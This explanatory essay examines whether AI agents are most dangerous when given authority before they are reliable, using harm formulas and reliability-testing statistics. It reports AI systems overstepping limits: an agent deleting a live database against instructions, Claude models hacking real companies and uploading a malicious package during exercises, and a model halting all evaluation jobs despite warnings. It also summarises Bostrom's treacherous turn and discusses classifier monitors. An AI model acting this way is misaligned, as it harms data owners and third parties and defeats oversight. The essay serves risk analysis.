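# The competence gap: are AI systems most dangerous when they can act but cannot yet be relied on?

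## What the competence gap is and what is claimed about it

The competence gap is a proposed source of danger from artificial intelligence. An AI system may become able to do consequential things, and its owners may let it do them, well before it can do them reliably. Some researchers hold that this period is the most dangerous because the system can do too little to cause much harm before it and seldom goes wrong after it. Others think the danger keeps growing as the system becomes more capable.

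A company might hand the upkeep of its customer database to an AI agent, meaning an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Every night the agent archives old records, rebuilds indexes and deletes temporary tables. It needs permission to delete tables, and the command that deletes a temporary table can also delete the customer table. If the agent does twenty jobs a night and gets 999 in every 1,000 right, it will do 7,300 jobs in a year and fail at about seven. Most of these failures will be minor, such as an index left half built or a job that has to run again. But if one of them deletes the wrong table and the backups are out of date, the company loses its records. This example is invented, but *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a real incident in which an assistant made by the software company Replit deleted a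 live database against its instructions.

An agent's *capability* is what it can do at least some of the time, under favourable conditions. Its *reliability* is how consistently and predictably it does a task, how well it copes with changed conditions, and how limited the harm is when it fails. Rabanser and colleagues took these four parts of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. An agent's *authority* is the set of actions it may take without a person approving each one. The *competence gap* exists when an agent has the capability and authority to take actions that require more reliability than it has.

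The end of that definition matters most, because the success rate an agent needs depends on the command. A rate of 99.9% is more than enough for rebuilding an index but too low for deleting tables, so the same agent can be in the gap only when it deletes tables. The company can get out of the gap by waiting for a better agent or by removing the delete permission, which it can do immediately.

Five researchers drew a similar distinction in Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They contrast uses in which the agent's output is the final action, such as autonomous database management, with coding assistants, whose suggestions a person reviews. They argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful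 as an assistant but unacceptable working alone. They also argue that accuracy is not a substitute for reliability, because two agents with identical accuracy can fail in different ways. If an agent always fails on the same recognisable kind of task, its owner can keep those tasks away from it, which isn't possible if its failures change with every run.

### Three claims

A person can accept the first of these and reject the rest:

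1. Capability arrives before reliability.
2. Expected harm is highest in between.
3. The harm has causes of its own, needs remedies of its own and could be catastrophic.

Capability arrives before reliability partly by definition. Doing a thing once is easier than doing it every time, so anything that improves gradually will pass through a stage of succeeding only sometimes. People can reasonably disagree about how long that stage lasts. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good*, call capability and reliability "somewhat orthogonal" and doubt that the techniques that get a system to 90% will get it to 100%. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) similarly rates the company's own model, Claude Mythos Preview, "highly capable, though not fully reliable" at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days, and reliable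 at a smaller set of simpler tasks.

The natural way to test the claim is to run the same agent on the same tasks repeatedly. The claim gains support if average success rises from one model to the next while consistency barely changes, and loses support if both rise together. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan studied two years of model releases and found that accuracy improved faster than consistency. In *New Paper*, a post about the study, they list ways they could be wrong. Their choice of metrics is partly subjective. Very high accuracy might make the remaining unreliability tolerable, though they set the threshold for unsupervised high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999%. A straight line through their data also reaches perfect reliability in about three years. They doubt that projection because of a reasonable hunch that each tenfold cut in failures will be about as hard as the one before, and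 four such cuts separate 90% from 99.999%.

The delay between a system becoming capable and becoming reliable does no harm if nobody relies on the system in the meantime. Aircraft systems, for example, have to meet reliability targets before they enter service, however well they perform in trials. So the delay produces a competence gap only where people give a system authority before it is reliable.

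The claim that expected harm is highest at intermediate reliability needs more support. Expected harm is the number of consequential actions a system takes, times the share that go wrong, times the average harm per failure. Improvement lowers the share that go wrong, but owners are also tempted to give a better system more work and higher-stakes work, which raises the other two numbers. Harm peaks in the middle only if the failure rate eventually falls fast enough to outweigh those increases. Long records of one kind of machine could show this if harm rose after its introduction and then fell while its use kept growing. Experiments could also help if a person paired with a half-reliable machine did worse than a person paired with a poor one or an excellent one. The claim would be refuted if harm kept rising as systems improved.

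An early version of the claim comes from aviation. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, argued that automatic equipment had reached an "intermediate level of intelligence", able to take over from people but not to handle every abnormality, and that designers should make it either less intelligent or more so. In one of his cases, from 1985, a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The autopilot corrected for the turn this would have caused, without alerting the crew, until it could correct no further. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. Norman points out that a human first officer doing the same job would probably have mentioned that the aircraft needed more and more correction.

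Yet the essay is awkward support for the claim that danger peaks at intermediate competence. Norman blamed missing feedback rather than automation itself, and one of his three cases involved no automation. He also reported that airliner accidents had become rarer as automation spread. A partly capable autopilot can make a rare emergency worse while still making flying safer overall.

Anthropic's risk update supports the opposite view. The company judged Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, and judged the overall risk very low but higher than for earlier models. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, quotes the company's explanation that a careful, seasoned mountain guide may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice, because the seasoned guide takes them on harder climbs. The update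 does not settle the matter, because it is a company's judgement about its own model and its threat model leaves out "honest mistakes", the kind of failure in the database case. But the mechanism in the analogy applies equally to mistakes, since a company that trusts its agent with one database will soon think of giving it ten.

The strongest claim is that competence failures have different causes from misuse and misalignment, need different remedies, and can do catastrophic harm. Princeton University researchers have argued the point about causes most directly. The government's request had named adversarial attacks, planted backdoors, and harm from uncompromised models as novel risks to agent security, and the researchers addressed the third. They wrote that an agent need not be misaligned to be a threat; an airline's agent might approve a refund on three of five identical attempts and refuse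 it on the other two. Incidents would support this part of the claim if nobody meant harm, the system was doing its assigned job, and neither screening users nor correcting the system's goals would have helped. It would lose support if investigations kept tracing such incidents to misuse or misalignment.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) pose a serious but partial challenge to concerns about the competence gap, on both remedies and scale. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's safety plan, they treat mistakes as a separate risk area and suggest several remedies: more capable models, staged deployment, automatic checks on actions before they take effect, and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes. They then set the subject aside, reasoning that ordinary safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely and should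 work about as well on AI mistakes. By "severe" they mean harm to humanity as a whole. They admit this is a very high bar, and losing a customer database would fall far below it. Anyone who fears a catastrophe from the competence gap has to show why the comparison with human error fails.

### How it differs from misuse and misalignment

An agent could delete the customers' table for several reasons. An employee with a grudge could tell it to, which is misuse because a person intends the harm. Or the agent's training may have rewarded low storage bills, so it deletes the table to save space. This is misalignment, a system's pursuit of goals its developers or users did not intend. Or the agent may be trying to do what the company wants but mistake the live database for a test copy. Only this last deletion belongs to the competence gap. Shah and colleagues give a larger-scale example, in which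 an agent running a power grid does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance and burns it out by overloading it.

Different measures could prevent these deletions. The company could restrict who gives the agent orders, look for a better-trained agent, or test its current agent on copies that look real. But removing the delete permission would have stopped all of the deletions, so problems with different causes can share a remedy. The DeepMind plan says that its risk areas are neither exclusive nor exhaustive.

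Some real cases are hard to classify. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that several Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. Claude Opus 4.7, whose assigned target was a fictional company, found a real company with a similar name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. On 30 July Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it reclassified them as misalignment of two kinds: biased reasoning about whether the surroundings were real, and recklessness in pursuit of the task.

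The evidence is mixed. In its written reasoning, Opus 4.7 identified the company as real but assumed that the exercise covered it, because the exercise network could reach it and the name matched. When investigators re-ran parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. It looks like the model misjudged the scope of the exercise, which it should have checked. Claude Mythos 5's actions are harder to excuse. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. In re-runs, stronger hints that the internet was real made little difference to its behaviour, and only unambiguous evidence stopped it.

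Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment from mistakes by whether the system *knowingly* goes against its developer's intent, so under their definitions the classification depends on what the model knew. Anthropic concedes that it was wrong to base its early account of the models' beliefs on the models' own statements. It also found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned exercise, so "unintended goal" doesn't describe either model well. Anthropic thinks none of this would have happened in a properly isolated test environment. Isolation limits what the models can reach, so it would have worked whether the behavior was misalignment or a mistake.

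### Where the idea comes from

In 2015, Pedro Domingos and Stephen Hawking made seemingly opposite remarks about the danger of AI. Domingos, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Washington, was responding to the fear that machines will become too smart and take over. He said the trouble at this stage is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world" (UW CSE, *Pedro Domingos and Dan Weld on the future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2015, a news post from his department). That October, Hawking, a physicist, wrote in a Reddit question-and-answer session, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". Tegmark (2015) reprinted his answers in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*.

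Hawking used "competence" to mean a superintelligent machine's skill at reaching its goals, which becomes a problem when those goals are misaligned with ours. The question he was answering was much closer to Domingos's view. A teacher of AI had suggested that the real danger is that AI, like any complex, half-understood code, behaves unpredictably in unusual cases. Hawking agreed that the media misrepresent the debate but did not address the unusual cases. His remark and Domingos's can both be true, since Domingos was talking about the machines of 2015 and Hawking about machines that did not exist. But smarter machines should help if the trouble is stupidity, as Domingos said, and would make things worse if it is competence.

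In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus named the worry "MAI risk", for mediocre AI. His *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* set aside the risk of superintelligent machines and focused on AI that is unreliable but widely deployed, both in how many people use it and in how much of the world it can reach. He argued that power matters more than intelligence and often comes down to access, since a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. He pointed to Adept, a company that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate more or less any software. Marcus's lasting contribution to the argument is this idea of access, which is close to what authority means in the database case.

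He gives less clear support to the rest of the claim. Most of the harms he goes on to describe, such as phishing and terrorist propaganda, are the work of criminals, so they are misuse. He also doesn't predict that the danger will peak. He thought future systems might be even more difficult to control and that things could well get worse. The Christian Science Monitor's *Test for humans*, from June of the same year, attributes a purer form of the worry to other scientists, who feared that people would start to trust computers that are not smart enough.

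"Competence gap" is not a settled term. Researchers more often write of a "capability-reliability gap", the phrase in the subtitle of the post by Rabanser and colleagues, but that term leaves out authority. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) uses "competence" in nearly the opposite sense, to refer to the competence of human overseers, who gradually lose it as they delegate more of their work to AI.

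## When risk should peak at middling competence, and when it should not

A formula for expected harm shows when the danger should peak. Let *N* stand for exposure, the number of consequential actions the system takes in a given period. Let *p* be the chance that an action goes harmfully wrong, and *S* be severity, the average harm when one does. Expected harm is then

*H* = *N* × *p* × *S*

Risk analysts have long multiplied the chance of a failure by its severity. Rabanser and colleagues follow Kaplan and Garrick (1981) and score an agent's safety by multiplying the chance that it breaks a constraint by the expected severity of the breach. That gives the risk of a single task. Multiplying by exposure gives the total risk for a month or a year, and the claim that there is a dangerous middle period refers to this total.

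Suppose a company replaces agent 1 with a better agent 2. Dividing the new expected harm by the old shows that harm rises exactly when

(*N*₂ × *S*₂) / (*N*₁ × *S*₁) > *p*₁ / *p*₂

If errors become ten times rarer, the company loses more than before only if the product of workload and stakes grows more than tenfold. The same reasoning applies to gradual improvement. The logarithm of *H* is the sum of the logarithms of *N*, *p* and *S*, so over any small step harm rises if the percentage growth in exposure plus the percentage growth in severity exceeds the percentage fall in the error rate. For harm to peak at middling competence, exposure and severity together must at first grow faster than the error rate falls, and later grow more slowly than it falls.

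These invented figures show how that could happen:

| Agent | Actions a month | Error rate | Cost of an error | Expected cost a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100 | 10% | $100 | $1,000 |
| Middling | 10,000 | 1% | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Strong | 100,000 | 0.001% | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Strong but less reliable | 100,000 | 0.1% | $5,000 | $500,000 |

The middling agent's error rate is a tenth of the weak one's, but its owner gives it 100 times the work at ten times the stakes, so expected cost rises a hundredfold. The strong agent's workload multiplied by its stakes is 50 times the middling agent's, but its error rate is 1,000 times lower, so expected cost falls to a twentieth and the peak is at the middling agent. The agent in the last row does the same work as the strong one, but its error rate of 0.1% is only ten times lower than the middling agent's, so expected cost keeps rising.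 For expected cost to fall at that workload, the error rate must be below 0.02%, or one error in 5,000 actions.

Cost per action, however, is $10 for both the weak and the middling agent, and $5 for the agent in the last row. An owner who tracked only that figure would think the last agent twice as safe as the middling one, although it loses five times as much money in total. Which figure matters depends on what would have happened without the agent. If people would have done the same 100,000 actions and caused $8 of damage with each, the last agent has prevented $300,000 of damage. If nobody would have done them, the whole $500,000 is new damage.

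For risk to peak, the growth of exposure and severity must also slow. An agent that maintains a company's databases has a limited amount of work to do, and it can't destroy more than it can reach. Once it does all the work and has access to everything, further gains in reliability can only reduce harm. But harm may keep rising if owners keep finding new work for the agent. The error rate may also stop falling, perhaps because some instructions are ambiguous to any reader, in which case harm stays at its highest level until someone reduces the agent's authority.

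The case for a dangerous middle depends on owners handing out authority too early, because the arithmetic doesn't make a middling agent dangerous by itself. If its owner gave it only the weak agent's 100 low-stakes actions, it would cost $100 a month.

### Why authority might outrun reliability

Owners tend to judge an agent by how well it usually does, but most of the expected harm may come from rare commands. Suppose 73 of the 7,300 jobs that the database agent does in a year are table deletions, and the rest are index rebuilds. A botched index costs $10 and a wrongly deleted table costs $1 million. If the agent fails at one in 1,000 of both kinds of job, the company should expect to lose about $72 a year on indexes and $73,000 on deletions. If failures then become ten times more common for deletions alone, the expected loss on deletions rises to $730,000, but the agent's overall success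 rate falls only from 99.90% to 99.89%, which the owner would be unlikely to notice. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

Something similar happened at Anthropic with Claude Mythos Preview. In the system card, a technical report published with the model in April 2026, Anthropic says the model seemed more reliable than any before it, so staff gave it more access and checked on it less often. They then saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a particular evaluation job, and it stopped every similar job anyone was running, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic had tested the model for 24 hours before letting staff use it as an agent, but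 the tests missed the most worrying behaviour, which was rare and appeared in long sessions that are hard to simulate. The company admits it did not know how risky the earlier versions were when it first deployed them.

Owners also tend to grant access in bulk. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks its user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of these requests and, after enough of them, stop paying close attention. A single setting turns off all the requests, so a developer who uses it to avoid being asked about harmless commands is no longer asked about dangerous ones either. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with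 around 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. The experienced users still watch the agent, though, and interrupt it in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users.

Giving an agent more authority need not increase harm if something else lowers the error rate. In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for many users, so that a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports that in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 89%. People therefore missed about 86% and the classifier 11%, a nearly eightfold difference. If those rates hold in ordinary use, exposure and severity together would have to grow about eightfold before the switch increased harm overall.

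Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, suggests that some developers may already be running hundreds or thousands of agents at once. An owner who goes from one agent to 1,000 copies multiplies exposure by 1,000 without making the agent any better, so each copy would have to make errors 1,000 times less often to keep total harm the same.

Competition adds to the temptation, because a company that waits for better reliability loses business in the meantime. The temptation is stronger when others pay for the damage. A company that bears only a tenth of the cost of its agent's errors can tolerate an error rate ten times as high as if it bore the full cost. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) lists steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation among the industries in which companies raced to the bottom on safety in this way.

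Some evidence seems to point the other way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users give its models less autonomy than the models can handle, which the company calls a "deployment overhang". In January 2026, 99.9% of Claude Code's uninterrupted stretches of work lasted less than about 45 minutes. The evaluation group METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

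But METR's estimate is for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures capability, and an agent that fails at half its tasks is far too unreliable to work alone on anything consequential. So users can give an agent less authority than its capability would allow and still give it more than its reliability justifies. They also don't seem to be more cautious when tasks are harder. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls* reports, from the same research, that people oversaw about 87% of the agents' work on simple tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

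Agents seem to get more freedom as their results improve. Anthropic reports that among its staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Intervening less could be a sensible response to a better agent. But doubling a success rate may reduce failures by much less than half. If success rose from 20% to 40%, for example, failures would fall only from 80% to 60%.

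### Arguments that the danger grows with ability

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) thinks AI systems could become safer for years as they improve, then suddenly become much more dangerous. In *Superintelligence*, he imagines a period in which driverless trucks crash and military drones fire on civilians. Investigators blame the systems' poor judgement, engineers build smarter ones, and accidents become rarer. People conclude from solid data that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then build a far more general system and test it in a sealed environment, where its behaviour improves as its intelligence grows, but it turns against them after they release it.

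Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. While the system is weak, cooperating is its best strategy whatever its goals are. Once it is strong enough that nobody can stop it, it pursues those goals directly. In the formula, *p* falls while the system is weak, then jumps along with *S*. Harm is therefore lowest at middling competence, which is the opposite of the competence-gap claim.

In one version of the story, the AI does not scheme at first. Its goal is to make its sponsor happy, so it gives helpful answers, displays a delightful personality and earns the sponsor money. Eventually it becomes intelligent enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Its goal is the same throughout, but it now has more options. A good track record is therefore weaker evidence of safety, even for a system that makes only honest mistakes, because an error rate measured under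 narrow authority may not hold under wider authority. For example, if an agent has never had permission to delete database tables, its record can't show how often it would delete the wrong one.

Bostrom's thought experiment shows that a falling accident rate is compatible with later disaster, but not how likely that disaster is. A system with bad goals might well reveal them while it is still weak, which is called a "sordid stumble". According to the AI Alignment Forum's entry on the *Treacherous Turn*, this is less likely to the extent that many tasks reward general ability and few reward having exactly human goals. Bostrom's view is also compatible with an earlier peak in harm. Harm from trucks and drones could rise as they spread, fall as they improve, and be followed years later by something much worse.

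Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview compares the model to a seasoned mountain guide, a comparison that does not depend on hidden goals. The seasoned guide can take clients to the most remote parts of harder climbs, and Anthropic says that greater scope and skill "can more than cancel out an increase in caution". This is the condition for rising harm, if the difficulty and remoteness of the climbs stand for severity and the guide's carelessness stands for the error rate.

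The card gives three reasons why a more capable model can be riskier. It does more damage when it acts on bad intentions or dangerously misunderstands a request, which raises *S*. It often chooses methods that are less intuitive to the user, so casual oversight catches fewer of its errors, which raises *p*. And because it is useful with more autonomy, people have an incentive to give it more powerful tools and watch it less, which can raise all three terms. The first reason includes honest mistakes, which Anthropic's separate risk update left out of its threat model.

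The formula also shows how much would have to change for the comparison to hold. *Overview*, an online summary of the system card, gives the rate of destructive actions in Anthropic's tests as 0.8%, down from 25% two model generations earlier, a 31-fold drop. If the tests resemble real use, total harm from such actions rose only if the product of exposure and severity grew more than 31-fold. That is easy to imagine, since five times as many actions, with the destructive ones seven times as severe, would be enough. The card directly supports part of this, reporting that the new model's reckless actions were rarer than its predecessors' but tended to have more dramatic consequences.

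Even so, Anthropic was comparing one model with those before it, and a rise in harm between two models is consistent with harm later peaking or continuing to rise. Clients also help choose the mountain, and if they took the seasoned guide on the novice's easy route, they would be safer than they were with the novice. The comparison convincingly describes how people tend to use a better guide, but they could choose differently.

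### Arguments that caution keeps the danger down

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that unreliable systems spread slowly in work where errors have serious consequences, which keeps exposure low until the systems improve. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts a person's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, to make decisions about that person. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how far each round of road testing could expand. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that an organisation will try a system on less critical work first, so one that lacks common sense should fail long before it gets access to consequential decisions.

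If they are right, risk could fall steadily as competence rises, instead of peaking in the middle. Each tenfold cut in errors reduces harm as long as it brings less than a tenfold increase in workload and stakes combined.

Not all of their examples support their argument. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which may well mean the doctor had already spotted the sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why complex models spread slowly. But the hospitals discovered the problem by using the tool on patients, so they had already given it more authority than its reliability justified.

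The record of self-driving companies is better evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Waymo expanded cautiously and leads the field. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety was part of the reason for these outcomes. Here too, though, punishment came after the public had been exposed to the risk, because a regulator could not remove Cruise's cars from the road until Cruise had deployed them.

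Kapoor and Narayanan expect markets to do much to discourage companies from deploying badly controlled AI, because it makes too many errors to be good business. They expect regulators to deal with cases where companies can push the cost of accidents onto others. They accept that this may fail where harm is hard to trace to a product, as with social media, or where adoption outpaces regulators, and they leave military AI out of their analysis. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they add that slow adoption does not restrain attackers. That is a problem of misuse, but it means that a low rate of adoption is a poor guide to total risk.

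AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply by forecasters who expect very fast progress, objects that the boldest adopters determine how quickly AI spreads. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but one survey found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. Another found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

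This is good evidence that people adopt AI quickly but weaker evidence that they give it authority. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still decides on the treatment. But people who keep the final say don't always use it. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), analysts followed their AI agent's preference 86% of the time, though researchers had assigned that preference at random.

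Adoption of AI agents has been very uneven across fields. Software development accounts for nearly half of the actions that agents take through Anthropic's public interface, and no other field accounts for more than a few percent. This is roughly the pattern Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, because much of a programmer's work is easy to test and undo. But a developer can also quickly give an agent access to databases and payment systems, where mistakes can be harder to undo.

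Narayanan and Kapoor have since sharpened their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly while human and organisational change sets the pace of its effects. They also complain about resistance to self-driving cars that are already safer than human drivers. Keeping a system out of use also does harm once it is more reliable than the people it would replace.

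A related hope is that early, low-stakes failures will teach people to be careful. The journalist Derek Thompson summarises Narayanan and Kapoor as saying that new technologies normally go through a period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up. On that account, harm peaks and then falls as people respond to accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor's own essay cites the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden stock-market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part. The crash led to new curbs, such as circuit breakers that halt trading.

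In a more recent case, Anthropic changed Mythos Preview's training several times in response to the incidents, and the company has not seen the same kind of severe misbehaviour in the final version. It also urged outside users not to deploy the model where a reckless action could do damage that is hard to reverse.

People don't always draw that lesson. In Bostrom's story, some people respond to the early accidents by calling for tighter oversight, but others call for smarter systems, and development continues. *AI Accidents*, a 2021 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that facial recognition had already led to false arrests, but that governments, businesses and militaries were preparing to use similarly fragile systems in critical roles.

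Owners also can't learn from failures that haven't happened yet. The middling agent in the table makes about 100 errors a month at $1,000 each, so its owner would soon notice and could cut back its work. But another agent could have the same expected cost of $100,000 a month from a one-in-1,000 chance each month of causing a $100 million loss. That loss would take 83 years on average to occur, and the owner would have no earlier warning.

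## Why reliability takes far more testing to show than capability

The owner in that last case could try to measure the danger in advance by running the agent and seeing whether anything goes wrong. To be 95% confident that the monthly chance of the loss is below one in 1,000, the owner would need about 3,000 months, or 250 years, without a loss.

Capability is far quicker to show than reliability. If an agent restores a corrupted database and an engineer checks the result, that one run proves the agent can do it at least some of the time. Even an agent that succeeds in only one attempt in ten has a 95% chance of at least one success in 29 attempts. Testers can therefore establish a capability in an afternoon but then need years to learn how often the agent fails. Owners usually have to decide how much authority to give the agent before that testing is finished.

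### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails a fraction *p* of its trials, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not change the odds for the next. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers commonly accept a 5% risk that a clean record will fool them, so they look for the failure rate at which a clean record would be that unlikely:

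(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended that surgeons remember it when someone reports a complication rate of zero. The rule is a good approximation even for short tests. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, gives exact bounds of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50, where the rule gives 15% and 6%.

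By this rule, 3,000 clean trials support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, and 300,000 support a rate below 1 in 100,000. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan proposed a range between these two rates for unsupervised high-stakes work. The database agent deletes 73 tables a year, so 3,000 clean deletions would take it 41 years. If one deletion goes wrong, the testers need enough trials, *n*, to bring the chance of *at most one* failure, (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, down to 5%. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, that is about 4,700 trials, or 65 years.

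The test also rejects many good agents. An agent that fails once in 2,000 trials on average has half the failure rate the standard allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure.

Some critics think the rule is too pessimistic. The bound is the highest failure rate that is still plausible given a record with no failures, and the true rate may be much lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several bounds makes the estimate even more pessimistic. If a job involves ten dangerous commands, each with a bound of 1 in 1,000, adding them gives a bound of 1 in 100 for the job, although it is very unlikely that all ten rates are as high as their bounds.

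*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Road crashes in the United States kill 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse than human drivers, a test fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need 12.5 years. By the same method, a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

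Matching human drivers is also the easiest thing to show. If the cars were 20% safer than people, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. If they were 5% safer, it would take 215 billion miles. Robotaxi companies have since driven many miles, but while carrying the public. As the cars get safer, deaths become rarer and improvements take longer to confirm. So a system could leave the competence gap long before anyone could show that it had.

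### Failure rates near one in a billion

Aviation sets much stricter targets. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, cite a common requirement that airliner systems have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure.

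*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, calculates how long testing to this kind of standard would take. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight runs for an average of ten billion hours between failures. Testers would wait about 1.1 million years to see a single failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

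Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result using Bayesian statistics, in which the observer starts with a prior belief and updates it on the evidence. For someone with no prior opinion of a program, the chance that it will run another *t* hours without failing, after already running *t*₀ hours without failing, is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and about one chance in 1,000 of lasting another million.

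Reliability improves more slowly as testing goes on, because developers find and fix the common faults first and the rare ones remain. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the improvement in one experimental program and found that its developers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

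Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and do so independently, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment with 27 versions and a million test inputs, Knight and Leveson found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli concluded that confirming independence at the required level would take as much testing as confirming reliability directly. When a company has one AI model check another's work, there is the same doubt about whether the two fail independently.

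Some software does seem to have been extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell system's telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in 1990. But they argued that nobody could know in advance that a particular product would do so well. According to the aviation software standard of the time, no available method gave trustworthy failure probabilities, so developers were expected to follow good practice and provide documentation instead.

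### Why AI makes the counting harder

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but agents' trials are often related. Suppose testers run 3,000 deletions, 100 on each of 30 databases. If the agent's mistakes depend entirely on how a database names its tables, the other 99 deletions in each database add no information. The testers effectively have 30 trials, so their upper bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%. *Physical AI* gives the same warning about robot trials that share a setup or an operator.

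How much a test record shows can depend just as much on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests for dangerous capabilities, in which the testers hope the agent will fail. One success would show that the agent has the capability, but showing that it *can't* do something is as slow as showing that it won't make a mistake. In the paper's example, testers split a dangerous task into four steps and start the agent ten times at each, and it fails all 40 times. They want 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, the 40 failures support that claim for up to 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps the steps it has completed, they support it for only 10. Both figures assume that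 success rates in the tests carry over to real use, which the tests do not check.

Agents also fail in ways that nobody has thought to test. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, asked when a developer can stop looking for new kinds of failure. They sorted the failures in about 5,000 recorded coding-agent sessions into 538 kinds. When they sampled from these sessions, they needed 3,045 on average to be 95% confident that the next one had less than a 10% chance of containing a new kind of failure. A developer would need far more sessions to be equally confident that the chance was below 1%.

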